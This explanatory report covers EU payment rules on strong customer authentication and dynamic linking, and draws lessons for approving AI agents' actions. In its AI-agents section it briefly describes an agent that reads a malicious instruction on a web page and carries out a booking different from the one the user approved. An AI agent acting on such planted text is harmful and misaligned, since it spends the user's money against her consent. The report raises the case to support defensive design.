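# Strong customer authentication and dynamic linking under PSD2 as a precedent for approving AI agents' actions

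## Background: what European payment law requires

Strong customer authentication is a security check that European Union law requires of banks and other payment firms when people pay electronically. The firm must verify the payer's identity with at least two independent pieces of evidence, such as a PIN and a phone. For payments over the internet, the law also requires dynamic linking, which ties the code produced by the check to one amount and one recipient, so that the code fails if either changes. Both rules come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) of 2015 and have applied since September 2019. They are a long-running practical test of consent to one specific transaction, and developers of AI agents now face a similar design problem.

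### A payment that changes on the way

Suppose a customer wants to send EUR 50 to a friend. She opens her bank's website on a laptop, types the amount and the friend's account number, and presses send. Malware on the laptop intercepts the order and changes it to a payment of EUR 5,000 to an account that a thief controls. Her screen still shows EUR 50 and the friend's name because the malware also controls the screen.

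Her password doesn't help, because she typed it correctly herself when she logged in. The bank can use it to confirm that the right person is at the keyboard, but not to check what she ordered.

An ordinary one-time code does little better. Suppose the bank gave her a small device that computes a new six-digit code every thirty seconds from a secret key and the time. The code stops a thief who has only her stolen password or who tries to reuse an old code. But the malware waits for her to type the current code, then sends it with the altered order. The bank finds the code genuine, current and unused. Because the code does not depend on the payment amount, the bank cannot tell that she entered it to approve EUR 50 and not EUR 5,000.

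Dynamic linking makes the authentication code depend on the payment. The customer's phone shows the amount and the recipient, and computes the code from those two details and a secret key. If malware changes a EUR 50 payment to a friend into a EUR 5,000 payment to a thief before the customer approves it, the phone shows the altered details and she can decline. If the malware makes the change after she approves, the bank checks her code against the altered order, finds no match, and refuses to pay.

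This protection works only if the phone shows the true payment details and the customer reads them. Malware that controls both the phone and the laptop therefore remains dangerous. The code also does not help if a caller persuades the customer that the thief's account is a safe place for her savings, because she will then approve the payment the thief wants.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets the technical standards for authentication under PSD2, requires payment firms to monitor for signs of malware during authentication and to protect the communication session against manipulation by unauthorised parties. When customers can use one device, such as a phone, both to order and to approve a payment, firms must run the security software in a separate protected environment and have ways to ensure that nobody has altered the device or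 its software.

### Authentication, consent and authorisation

Under PSD2, a payment order is an instruction to a payment provider to carry out a payment. The payer is the person or firm that holds a payment account and allows a payment order from it, and the payee is the intended recipient of the money. The payment provider is the bank, electronic money institution or other regulated firm that offers the payment service.

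It is easy to run authentication, consent and authorisation together, and the malware case is a good way to pull them apart. Authentication is a procedure. The provider verifies who the user is, or whether the use of a particular payment instrument, such as a card, is valid. Consent is the payer's agreement to the payment. PSD2 lists 48 definitions and consent is not among them; Article 64 leaves its form and procedure to the agreement between payer and provider, so in practice it may be a tap in an app or a code in a box. Authorisation is a legal status, and it depends on consent: a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it. (Confusingly, the directive also uses "authorisation" for the licence that a payment firm needs in order to operate.)

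So with an ordinary one-time code, the EUR 5,000 payment passed authentication but was still unauthorised, because the customer had consented only to send EUR 50 to a friend. This distinction affects whether she gets her money back. A provider that learns of an unauthorised payment must generally refund it by the end of the next business day, though a payer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose that protection.

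If the customer denies approving the payment, Article 72 requires the provider to prove that the payment passed authentication, that its records are accurate, and that no technical breakdown affected the transaction. The provider's record that someone used the payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. This caution is justified for an ordinary one-time code, because the bank's log of the malware attack would look just like the log of an honest payment, with the right customer, the right code and the same EUR 5,000. A code specific to the amount and the payee is better evidence because it connects the approval to the disputed details. However, it still only shows what a device approved, and the customer may not have read the screen or somebody else may have been holding the phone.

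### When a provider must check, and when it must link

Article 97(1) of PSD2 requires strong customer authentication when a payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment, or does anything else through a remote channel that may carry a risk of fraud or other abuse. The check uses two or more elements from the categories of knowledge (something only the user knows, such as a PIN), possession (something only the user possesses, such as a particular phone) and inherence (something the user is, verified by a fingerprint, for example). The elements must be independent, meaning that the breach of one does not make the others less reliable. Providers may skip the check for some lower-risk payments, under certain conditions.

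Article 97(1) alone would not have protected the customer with the infected laptop. Checking two elements confirms her identity more securely than a password does, but her identity was never in doubt. She could have passed checks of her PIN, phone and fingerprint while the malware rewrote her payment order.

Article 97(2) addresses that gap for electronic remote payments by requiring the authentication to include elements that "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee". A payment is remote if the payer or payee starts it over the internet or through a device that can be used for distance communication. This includes online transfers but not card payments at a shop counter, which are electronic and still subject to Article 97(1).

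Dynamic linking is required only for remote payments, for two reasons given in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. The first is fraud. Recital 3 of the European Commission's technical standards cites a higher risk of fraud in remote payments, while recital 12 describes the risk as "slightly higher" when the buyer is not physically present. Neither recital cites figures. The second reason, in recital 95 of PSD2, is the payer's knowledge. Internet and other remote services should use dynamic codes so that users are always aware of the amount and payee they are authorising.

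The recitals do not explain in detail why the directive treats online payments differently from payments in a shop, but the reason is probably that an attacker has more opportunities to change the payee or the amount online. A buyer in a shop stands in front of the payee and can usually read the amount on the terminal. An online payer knows the payee and the amount only through software, and the same software sends the payment order.

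### The four requirements of dynamic linking

PSD2 states the principle in one sentence and leaves the detail to technical standards, which the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, drafted and the Commission adopted. Article 5(1) of those standards contains four requirements. The provider must adopt security measures which ensure that:

1. the payer is aware of the amount and the payee;
2. the authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to when initiating the payment;
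3. the code that the provider accepts corresponds to that original amount and to the identity of that payee;
4. any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Dynamic linking works only when the details that the payer sees are the same details that the code protects. The awareness requirement covers what the payer sees and the rest of the list covers the code, so a system can meet one and fail the other. A bank might text a customer the amount, the payee and a code, but then accept that code for any order from her. She has all the information she needs, but malware can still use the code for a different payment. Or an app might compute a code specific to the order as soon as she touches the fingerprint sensor, without showing her anything. If malware changes the order first, the app produces a valid code for paying EUR 5,000 to the thief, and every later check succeeds.

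The requirements on specificity, matching and invalidation apply at different moments. Specificity governs how the code is generated. Matching governs what the provider does when the code arrives. Without it, a code could depend on the amount and still protect nobody, because the provider might never compare it with the order. Invalidation governs what happens if the details change between those two moments, whatever the reason. If an online shop adds a EUR 4 delivery charge after the customer has approved EUR 60, her code does not cover EUR 64, and where the rules require strong customer authentication she has to approve the new total. A code check cannot distinguish the shop's honest change from a thief's, so a rule that a machine can apply will inconvenience some honest parties.

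Article 5(2) also requires providers to ensure the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the amount, the payee and whatever they display to the payer, through every phase of the authentication. This provision applies to the laptop screen in the example, which kept showing EUR 50 after the order had changed. Without it, a provider could argue that it had informed the payer by sending the right details to a screen that an attacker could rewrite.

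Dynamic linking also builds on the general rules for codes in Article 4, which cover logins as well as payments. The European Commission requires providers to accept each code only once, so an attacker cannot reuse the code from a EUR 50 transfer to repeat that transfer, even though the amount and payee would match. Providers must also ensure that nobody can forge a code, work out a new one from earlier ones, or use a code to learn anything about the PIN or other elements behind it. After at most five consecutive failed attempts within a given period, they must block the action, at least temporarily.

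None of this prescribes a technology. Recital 4 names one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs as possible solutions, provided that they meet the security requirements. Ordinary one-time passwords did badly against the malware, but a six-digit code can be dynamically linked if the bank generates it for one particular order, shows the customer the details of that order, and accepts the code for nothing else. The two kinds of code can look the same to a customer because the difference is in how the provider generates and checks them.

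### From the 2015 directive to the Payment Services Regulation

The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU signed PSD2 on 25 November 2015. Member states had until 13 January 2018 to put the directive into national law, but Article 97 would apply only 18 months after the technical standards entered into force. The Commission adopted the standards in November 2017, and the EU published them in its Official Journal on 13 March 2018, so Article 97 began to apply in September 2019.

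A replacement for PSD2 is close to adoption. The Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) and a third directive, PSD3, in June 2023 (Linklaters, *PSD3 breakthrough*). PSD3 will mainly govern the licensing and supervision of payment firms. The PSR will contain the rules on transparency, users' rights and strong authentication (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). As a regulation, it will apply directly in every member state, without the need for national laws. One of the reform's aims is to tackle payment fraud (Council of the EU, 2026).

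Parliament voted on its first-reading text in April 2024, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *PSD3*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the PSR agreement on 5 May 2026 by 50 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). On 29 October the Council adopted its first-reading position by 27 votes to 0.

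After that vote, the PSR still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature, and publication in the Official Journal to become law, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), a payments practitioner's note of 2 November. The committee's chair had said in May that she would recommend accepting the Council's text without amendment. Parliament does not appear to have voted on it yet, as the PSR is not among the highlights in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for either November session. The PSR has no publication date, so the date its rules will start to apply is not yet set. PSD2 and its technical standards remain in force.

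### The same problem with AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to act for a user, for example by booking a flight, sending an email or deleting files. Many agents ask the user to approve an action first, which raises the same problem that banks face with payments. A user who clicks "yes" to a EUR 240 flight has shown that she is present and willing, but unless the system ties that click to the flight, the price and the airline, the same click could approve a different booking. This could happen because the price changed, the agent made a mistake, or a web page the agent read contained a malicious instruction. PSD2 already covers one kind of intermediary, the payment initiation service, which starts a payment at the payer's request from an account held with another provider. Under Article 66, the service may not change the amount, the payee or any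 other feature of the transaction, and Article 97(4) extends dynamic linking to the payments it initiates. An AI agent can be a harder case because it often chooses the payee and the amount itself, and the user may learn of both only from the agent's description.

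## Choosing which details an approval covers

Dynamic linking ties a customer's approval to the amount and the payee, but not to other details of the purchase, such as the model, delivery address or delivery time. If a customer buys a EUR 300 phone online and malware replaces her address with a thief's, the amount and the payee stay the same, so her authentication code remains valid. The bank pays the shop, and the shop sends the phone to the thief.

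### Why the amount and the payee

The recitals explain why remote payments need a link, but not why the link should cover only the amount and the payee. The most likely reason is that the bank acts on these two details, so it can check the code against them before it pays. It doesn't see what the customer is buying. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted on guidance for the British version of the rules, respondents pointed out that card issuers cannot view the information merchants provide, according to the FCA's *Changes to the SCA-RTS and to the guidance* (2021). If a customer were buying a phone, linking the code to the model would protect them only if the shop checked the code before sending the phone.

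The amount and the payee also matter most to a thief who wants to take money directly from the account, because he has to change at least one of them. To steal goods by using a false delivery address, he needs a real purchase to hijack and somewhere to receive the parcel.

The main guidance on harder cases comes from the European Banking Authority's (EBA) public question-and-answer service. The EBA's *Single Rulebook Q&A* explains that the answers are not legally binding, but the EBA and national supervisors scrutinise how firms apply them. The European Commission answers questions that require interpreting EU law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can answer those authoritatively.

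The approval does not cover the date either. PSD2 and the technical standards set no time limit on an authentication, according to the EBA's *Q&A 2019_4797*, which deals with hotel bookings. A guest can approve a payment in March and the hotel can collect it in August, as long as the hotel and the sum stay the same. The approval also does not cover the payment's purpose. If a tenant sends her landlord EUR 900, the code is valid whether she means it as rent or as a deposit.

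The PSR will not add to the details an approval must cover. Article 85(8) of the compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2026), again requires a link to an amount and a payee. Article 83 lets the payer's bank analyse other details to detect fraud, including the time of a payment and the device used to make it. The bank might therefore stop a payment made at an odd hour or from an unfamiliar phone, even though the customer's approval did not cover the time or the device.

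### What identifies a payee

A payee can have a name, an account number and a merchant number in a card system, and the technical standards don't say which of them to use to identify the payee. Some authentication devices have only number keys, while an international bank account number (IBAN) also contains letters, so the EBA was asked whether a bank could compute the authentication code from the digits alone. *Q&A 2019_4556* allows a bank to include a meaningful part of the IBAN in the code, "or none at all", provided that the bank meets the four requirements of dynamic linking.

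An authentication code can be linked to a payee without containing any information about the payee. The bank can store a random code with one payment order in its own records and cancel the code if the IBAN changes.

A bank has less freedom to leave out payee details when the customer's own device computes the code. If the device uses only the last four digits of the IBAN, roughly one account in 10,000 will share them, and the code alone cannot be used to distinguish those accounts. The bank would need another way to ensure that a change of payee invalidates the code. How much of the IBAN the code must cover therefore depends on what else the bank checks.

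Choosing which details to show the customer is a separate problem. An IBAN identifies a single account but means little to most people. Names are easier to recognise, but several payees can share one. Banks can partly address this by checking that the name matches the account.

### When an intermediary takes the booking

When a guest books a hotel, a booking site often takes the card details and the hotel charges the card later under its own merchant number. An industry association asked the EBA whether an authentication under the site's number would be valid for the hotel's charge. The EBA replied in *Q&A 2019_4796* that the guest must see the hotel's name, as the payee, during authentication, and that the authentication code must be specific to the hotel. It did not address merchant numbers. It added that nobody has to tell the guest about intermediaries acting for the hotel, and that the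 rules do not specify how the hotel and its intermediaries should deal with each other.

This seems right. A guest who sees only the booking site's name cannot tell which of its thousands of hotels will take her money.

The Commission asks for slightly more when the guest gives the hotel a mandate, a standing permission to take later payments such as a no-show fee. In its answer in the EBA's *Q&A 2019_4794*, the Commission says she can give the mandate through a booking site if the mandate names the hotel, but she should also know that the site is acting on the hotel's behalf.

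Marketplaces are harder because the platform may collect the money and pass it on to the seller. In an answer about which platforms PSD2 regulates, the EBA discussed a platform that "receives payment on behalf of the payee", which treats the seller as the payee even though the platform gets the money first. But that answer does not settle which name a buyer must see. The hotel answers are the closest guide, though an imperfect one, because in those cases the hotel collects its own money.

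A single checkout can also involve several payees. If a customer buys from one merchant and then adds an item from another, each payment needs its own authentication, according to the Commission's answer in the EBA's *Q&A 2019_4776*. If both items are in one basket and the payments form a batch, one code can cover the total and both payees.

The travel industry has built something similar. Amadeus, a travel technology company, describes a trip in which the customer authenticates once with the travel site, for the full amount. The airline, the hotel and the car rental firm then each take their own payment, using a "silent" authentication that refers back to the first one. Suppose the flight costs EUR 500, the hotel EUR 300 and the car EUR 100. By the logic of the hotel answers, a screen that shows the EUR 900 total and the travel site's name would not be enough, because three other businesses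 will take the money.

Arrangements like this have drawbacks. EMA (2022), a trade body for electronic money firms, wrote in response to a questionnaire on PSD2 that authentication and dynamic linking had "severely impacted" remote payments in travel and entertainment, where intermediaries are common. EMA represents firms that bear the burden, but its complaint is plausible, since someone has to identify every payee before the customer leaves the page.

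### Amounts that nobody knows yet

A customer may touch the fingerprint sensor a few seconds before the shop's system sends her bank the total. The EBA's *Q&A 2020_5366* allows the bank to link the authentication code to the amount and the payee at any stage before she finally authorises the payment.

For fuel, hotel extras and groceries sold by weight, nobody knows the final sum until after the customer has approved the payment. Banks have long handled this for card payments by blocking a sum in the account, so that the customer cannot spend it elsewhere, and taking the actual amount later. Under Article 75 of PSD2, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the bank may block the money only if the customer has consented to the exact sum. Article 5(3)(a) of the European Commission's technical standards requires the authentication code to be specific to that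 sum.

Suppose a driver starts a fuel pump through an app and approves EUR 100. Her bank blocks that amount, and she takes EUR 62 of fuel. The bank pays EUR 62 and releases the other EUR 38. Her authentication code was specific to EUR 100 but remains valid for the smaller payment, so in effect she has approved a maximum.

The European Banking Federation, a trade association, asked the EBA whether the final amount could also be higher than the approved one if customers know that the price may vary, agree to pay on that basis, and the increase stays within what they could reasonably expect. Its best example was online grocery shopping, where a shop worker may weigh the vegetables and replace missing items at 4 a.m., long after the customer has logged out. Asking the customer to authenticate again would delay the order or cause it to fail.

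The federation also argued that a second authentication would add no security, because the customer had already authenticated a genuine purchase. It read the rule that a change invalidates the code as applying only to changes made during authentication. It also pointed out that PSD2 already entitles payers to a refund if the final amount exceeds what they could reasonably have expected. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, made the same argument about refunds.

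Under the EBA's *Q&A 2020_5133*, if the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must match it. If the exact amount of a card payment is not known, the bank may pay a final sum up to the approved amount. For a higher sum, it must authenticate the customer again for the final amount or decline the payment. This applies whether or not the bank has blocked any funds.

The federation has a point about theft, since a thief gains nothing when a grocery bill rises by a few euros and the shop still gets the money. But the bank cannot see why the bill rose. The refund right also protects the customer less than a ceiling does, because it helps only after the money has gone and only if she notices. Under Articles 62 and 63 of the PSR text, she has eight weeks to claim, and the bank can ask her to prove that the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected.

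In November 2021, the FCA took a position closer to the industry's. Under its guidance, a higher final amount needed no new authentication if the shop had said the price could rise, the customer had agreed to this, and the rise was within the customer's reasonable expectations. The FCA thought a rise of more than 20% was "very unlikely" to qualify. It chose 20% because that figure reflected market practice and was the most that card schemes allowed. The final amount included shipping and taxes, so a shop could not add those on top.

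### A EUR 80 grocery order that ends at EUR 86

A customer approves a payment of EUR 80 for a grocery order. The shop has run out of her usual coffee and sends a more expensive one, which raises the bill by 7.5%, to EUR 86.

Under the EBA's answer, her code does not cover EUR 86. Her bank must ask her to authenticate the new sum or decline the payment. The shop can avoid both by leaving out the coffee or by charging EUR 80 and absorbing the difference. It could also charge the extra EUR 6 as a separate payment, but the European Banking Federation objected that this would duplicate the shop's fees and put two confusing entries on the customer's statement. Under the FCA's guidance, the bank could pay the EUR 86 without asking again if the shop had warned her that the price might rise, as EUR 86 is below the 20% mark of EUR 96.

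The shop could also allow for substitutions by showing an estimate of EUR 80 at checkout and asking her to approve up to EUR 92. The final EUR 86 is below that ceiling, so the code is valid and the shop doesn't have to wake her at 4 a.m. for another approval. If the bill came to EUR 95, she would have to authenticate again. If her bank blocks the EUR 92, she can't spend that money until the bank releases it. However, the EBA applies the same rule when the bank blocks nothing, so the shop can use a ceiling without having her money blocked.

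A ceiling protects the payer only if it is reasonably close to the expected price. A shop that asked every customer to approve EUR 500 would rarely need a second authentication, but the approval would mean little. Article 75 of PSD2 requires consent to the exact sum that the bank blocks but does not limit its size. Article 61 of the Council of the European Union's text adds that the blocked sum must be in proportion to what the payer can reasonably expect to pay. That limit applies to blocked funds, so it may not prevent a high ceiling where the bank blocks nothing.

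Suppose the shop sends the order in two parcels, worth EUR 50 and EUR 30. Monetico, a payment gateway, tells merchants to charge only for what they ship, and Worldline, a payment processor, lets them authenticate one amount and charge another, partly to allow for split deliveries. This fits a ceiling if the charges total no more than EUR 80. The legal basis is less clear than for a single lower charge, because the EBA's answer on variable amounts covers one final sum, and under the technical standards a bank may accept each authentication code only once. Someone also has to keep a running total, because two charges of EUR 50 would each be below the ceiling but together exceed it.

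### Files with thousands of payees

Companies often pay salaries or suppliers by sending their bank one file of many payments. Article 5(3)(b) of the technical standards lets a payer approve such a batch with one code, which must be specific to the batch's total amount and payees.

The Central Bank of Malta asked whether the code had to cover every account number in a file that might contain thousands. The EBA's *Q&A 2018_4435* confirms that it does. Where the bank identifies payees by IBAN, the code must depend on every IBAN, and it becomes invalid if anybody changes, adds or deletes one.

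The requirement for the screen is looser. The payer "should be able to check" the list of payees if they wish, according to the EBA's *Q&A 2018_4415*. A finance officer who approves 3,000 payments can therefore look at the total, leave the list unopened and still count as aware of the payees. There is probably no practical alternative, since nobody reads 3,000 names on a phone. But leaving the list unopened makes the approval weaker evidence that the officer knew whom the company was paying. The code shows that the list did not change after approval, so if a fraudster added a false supplier the day before, the code protects that entry along with the real ones.

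Article 5(3)(b) also has a gap, because it ties the authentication code to the total and the payees but not to how much each payee gets. Suppose a company owes its suppliers EUR 400,000, and a dishonest supplier is due EUR 200 of it. Malware raises his payment to EUR 150,000 and lowers the others to match. The total and the payees are unchanged, so on a literal reading the code may remain valid. The general duty in Article 5(2) to protect the integrity of amounts and payees may well forbid this result, but a safer design would make the code depend on every line of the payment file, including the individual amounts.

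### Which changes would make the person withdraw consent?

These cases suggest that an approval should cover a detail if the person would withdraw consent were it to change. A hotel guest would withdraw consent if her money went to a different hotel, but she is unlikely to care if the hotel switches booking partners. A driver who approved EUR 100 would object to paying EUR 120 but not EUR 62. An approval can therefore set a maximum for the amount, but the payee has to match exactly.

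The test produces a longer list of details than payment law does. It includes the delivery address, since nearly everyone would withdraw consent if a shop were about to post their new phone to a stranger. Price is also a poor guide to which substitutions matter. A customer with a nut allergy might happily pay EUR 86 for an order with better coffee but refuse a EUR 79 order with a different cereal. Yet her code for EUR 80 would cover only the cheaper order.

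Payment law leaves the address and the cereal out of the approval because the bank cannot check them, but the shop can. It could ask the customer at checkout which items it may replace, and have staff check her answer before packing the order.

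## Producing and checking the authentication code

Once a bank has decided which details an approval covers, it needs a code that stops working if any of them changes. Card readers, phone apps and web browsers produce these codes differently, but most follow the same steps.

### From payment order to accepted code

Suppose a customer orders a payment of EUR 120 on her bank's website.

1. The bank writes the amount, the currency and the payee's account number into a record with an exact format.
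2. It adds a random value that it has not used before. Without one, two payments of EUR 120 to the same account would produce the same code.
3. The customer's device displays the amount and the payee.
4. She unlocks a secret key on the device with a PIN or a fingerprint. The device is the possession element of strong customer authentication, and the PIN or fingerprint is the second element.
5. The device computes a code from the record and the key.
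6. The bank checks the code against its own copy of the record.
7. If the code is valid, the bank marks it as used and makes the payment in the record.

In step 6, it matters that the bank uses its own copy. Suppose malware has changed the order in the bank's system to EUR 1,200. If the bank checked the code against a record that the customer's browser sent back, the malware could return the original record for EUR 120. The code would pass, and the bank would pay EUR 1,200.

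### Keyed hashes and digital signatures

The calculation in step 5 is usually a keyed hash or a digital signature. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a small change in the data gives an unrelated number. A keyed hash also takes a secret key as input, so only someone with the key can compute the result. A common one is HMAC:

t = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

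c = t mod 1,000,000

Here m is the record, including the random value, and K is the secret key, padded with zeros to a standard length. H is the hash function, such as SHA-256. The constants a and b are public and the same for everyone. The sign ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (an "exclusive or"), and ‖ joins them end to end. The result t is a large number, and c is its last six digits, which the customer types into the bank's website. The bank also has K, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results.

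With a digital signature, the customer's device and the bank hold different keys. The device signs with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with a matching public key. In RSA, one of the older methods, the signature s is:

s = P(H(m))ᵈ mod N

The bank accepts it if:

sᵉ mod N = P(H(m))

H and m mean the same as before, and P pads the hash to the length of N. N is the product of two large primes, which the device keeps secret. N and e make up the public key, and d is the private key. The device chooses e and d so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo N, gives back the original number. The method is secure only if nobody can feasibly work out d from N and e.

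An RSA signature with a 2,048-bit modulus N can be up to 617 decimal digits long. That is too long for a customer to type into a website, so the device needs a data connection to send it to the bank. Card readers use a keyed hash instead because the bank can still check it when the device shortens it to six digits.

### When EUR 120 becomes EUR 1,200

In an invented example, the customer's device computes the code 418207 for a payment of EUR 120 to account 04567812. Malware then changes the amount in the bank's system to EUR 1,200. The bank repeats the calculation with the new amount, gets 930562, and refuses the payment because the codes differ. The chance that both amounts give the same six digits is one in a million.

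A thief without the key can still guess codes, but Article 4 of the technical standards requires the bank to block him after at most five failures in a row. If every six-digit code is equally likely, the chance that one of five guesses is right is 1 in 200,000.

The odds look worse for the bank as a whole. A thief with the passwords of 200,000 customers could make five guesses on each account, and would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one six-digit code right. If blocks are temporary, five guesses a day on a single account for a year would give him about a 1 in 550 chance. Article 4(4) therefore requires banks to consider the risks when they decide how long a block lasts and how many retries to allow. It sets no minimum code length, though five guesses at a four-digit code would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of success.

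The codes banks use can be weaker than their length suggests. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (*Optimised to Fail*, 2009) reverse-engineered the card readers that British banks gave their customers. NatWest's codes kept 20 bits of the keyed calculation's result, which allows about as many values as six decimal digits. Barclays kept 17 bits, or 131,072 values, and filled the rest of the code mostly with digits from a counter. A thief who could predict the counter would have had about a 1 in 26,000 chance of finding a valid code in five guesses.

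Under Article 4(3)(a), a failed attempt must also not reveal which element was wrong. Otherwise a thief could find the right PIN and then work on the other element. The British readers confirmed whether a PIN was correct, and Drimer and colleagues warned that a mugger could use one to check whether a victim had given him the right PIN.

### Five ways to produce the code

| Method | Where the key is | What the code depends on | Who checks it |
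|---|---|---|---|
| Card reader (chipTAN) | On the bank card, with a copy at the bank | Payee's account, amount and a start code | The bank |
| SMS code | The customer needs no key | Often nothing, because the bank stores a random code with the order | The bank |
| Bank app | On the phone | The record that the bank sends to the app | The bank |
| 3-D Secure | With the card issuer or a firm acting for it | Purchase data that the card scheme selects | The issuer or the card network |
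| Secure Payment Confirmation | On the customer's device | Amount, payee, card and a random challenge | The bank |

chipTAN is a German method that uses a small reader and the customer's bank card. The card computes the code, while the reader supplies a keypad and a display. German banks' joint committee sets out two ways to use it in Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *HHD enhancement for optical interfaces* (2018). In manual mode, the customer copies a start code from the bank's website, then types the payee's account number, the bank's sorting code and the amount from her invoice. In optical mode, the reader picks up the data from a flickering graphic or a QR code on her computer screen. It then shows her the details one at a time, for example account 12345678 and EUR 22.45, and she confirms each before the six-digit code appears. The start code doesn't appear on the display in optical mode,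 but the card includes it in the calculation so that the result is fresh.

Malware on the computer can send the reader a false record, but the false details then appear on a display that the malware does not control. The data also travels only from the computer to the reader.

But a card reader does not guarantee dynamic linking. When Drimer and colleagues studied NatWest's system, customers typed an eight-digit number made up of four random digits and the last four digits of the payee's account. The number did not include the amount, so the code would have been the same for £120 and £1,200. Barclays had customers type the full account number and the amount. *Designed to Fail* (2012), a study of a card reader that connects to a computer by USB, notes that eight digits leave little room for anything meaningful to the user. Often they are just a random number, so the user has no real idea what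 she is approving.

With SMS codes, the customer needs no reader or key. The bank generates a code, stores it with the order, and texts it to her with the amount and the payee. Her phone number acts as the possession element, so the method depends on the phone company not giving that number to anyone else.

With a bank app, the phone holds the key and the bank sends the record to the app. The customer checks the details and unlocks the key with her fingerprint, and the app returns a signature. She doesn't have to type the code, so it can be as long as the bank likes. But a phone also runs other software, so it is more exposed to malware than a card reader. *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking* demonstrates an attack that manipulated transactions in the authentication apps of several German banks, including Deutsche Bank and Commerzbank. The risk is greatest when the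 banking app and the authentication app run on the same phone. Apps have nevertheless begun to replace chipTAN. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, offers one version of chipTAN only to existing customers, according to its online banking guide (2025).

3-D Secure is the protocol that card issuers use to authenticate online shoppers. The shop sends the purchase details to a server that acts for the issuer. The server authenticates the customer, perhaps through her bank app or an SMS code, and returns an authentication value to the shop. The shop attaches this value to its payment request. The issuer, or the card network on its behalf, checks the value before approving the payment.

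The authentication value is therefore a message that the shop carries from one part of the issuer's system to another. The customer never sees it, and her device does not compute it. The 3-D Secure standard leaves the formula to each card scheme, so the value may or may not depend on the amount and the payee. If it doesn't, the issuer must compare those details with its own record of what the customer approved.

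### Transaction confirmation in web browsers

A bank app works only for that bank's customers, and a card reader is an extra device to carry. Engineers have tried for years to build transaction confirmation into the web itself. They started with WebAuthn, a standard that lets people log in to websites with a key pair stored on a phone, a laptop or a security key. The device or program that holds the key is called an authenticator.

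The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the WebAuthn Level 1 standard in March 2019, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Level 1 included two optional extensions for confirming transactions. One of them, txAuthSimple, let a website send a short text, such as "Pay EUR 120 to Anna", which the authenticator would display and include in the data it signed.

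Level 2 dropped both extensions. Lundberg (2021) explained in a discussion of the standard that the major browsers had no plans to support them, so support from the authenticator alone was not enough. Rusnak (2021) called the removal "a great shame" and pointed out that security keys with displays were already on the market. Waite (2021) replied that the Level 1 definitions remained valid but did not work in practice.

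A bank can still get a transaction signed with plain WebAuthn by putting the transaction's details in the challenge, the random value that a website sends for the authenticator to sign. The security company Thales documents a product with a similar design, in which a server adds a random value and the bank's own application displays the payment. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) objects that the challenge exists to prevent replay attacks, that every bank would have to invent its own format, and that nothing in WebAuthn ensures that the customer sees the details.

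Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is the W3C's alternative for payments. The shop passes the browser the amount, the payee, the card details and a challenge from the bank. The browser displays the payment details in its own window, which a malicious website cannot bypass. The customer confirms with her fingerprint, the authenticator signs the details, and the shop forwards the signature to the bank.

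In SPC the shop supplies the details that the customer sees, so a dishonest shop could request USD 100 from the bank but have the browser show a price of USD 1. The W3C requires the bank to catch this by comparing the signed amount with the amount the shop requested. The bank must also check the payee, the card, the challenge and the website where the payment took place.

SPC protects against a dishonest shop better than against a hijacked browser. The browser collects the payment details, and the authenticator has no place to put them, according to the March minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026). A hijacked browser could therefore show EUR 120 while requesting a signature for EUR 1,200. Banks have raised a similar concern about customers who use a phone to approve a purchase on a computer. One participant suggested showing the payment on the phone, which would bring back the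 main idea of the extensions that Level 2 dropped.

Adoption has been slow. In June 2023, SPC first became a Candidate Recommendation, a late stage in the W3C's process, and W3C (2023) presented it as a way to meet requirements such as those of PSD2. It was still at that stage in July 2026. To advance, it needs two independent browser implementations that work together. Chrome and Edge support it but Firefox and Safari do not, according to Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation*. Chrome and Edge are built on the same open-source code, so they probably don't count as independent. According to a Google engineer in the November minutes of W3C's *Web Payments WG* (2025), Google offered to add SPC to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, but got no response.

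In August 2026, a Google participant described SPC use as "mostly for pilots" in the minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026). The longest-running pilot is by Stripe, a payment processor, and Wise, a money transfer company. In 2022, SPC raised the share of completed purchases by 7% compared with one-time codes, but the gain fell to 1% when the companies expanded the pilot. Stripe's product manager attributed the smaller gain partly to Wise's existing checks, which already worked well. The bigger obstacle to expansion was the extensive compliance work each new issuer had to do before it could rely on Stripe, because a regulated issuer remains responsible for authentication.

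SPC also covers only payments. *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (Lindemann, 2024) proposed a new version of the old extension because browsers had no standard way to show and approve other transactions. WebAuthn has since reached Level 3, and new features are due in Level 4, so any revival will probably have to wait until then.

### What the code proves in a dispute

A card reader can compute the authentication code from the payment details, or the bank's server can store a random code with the order. Both methods stop a payment whose details have been changed, but they differ as evidence if a customer later denies approving a payment.

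Suppose a customer says she approved EUR 120, the bank says she approved EUR 1,200, and both agree that she entered the code 418207. If the server picked the code at random, it is not evidence for either amount, because only an entry in the bank's database links it to a payment amount. Article 29 of the European Commission's technical standards requires detailed transaction logs with synchronised timestamps, which should make later changes easier to detect. But the bank keeps the log, so the court still has to trust the bank's record.

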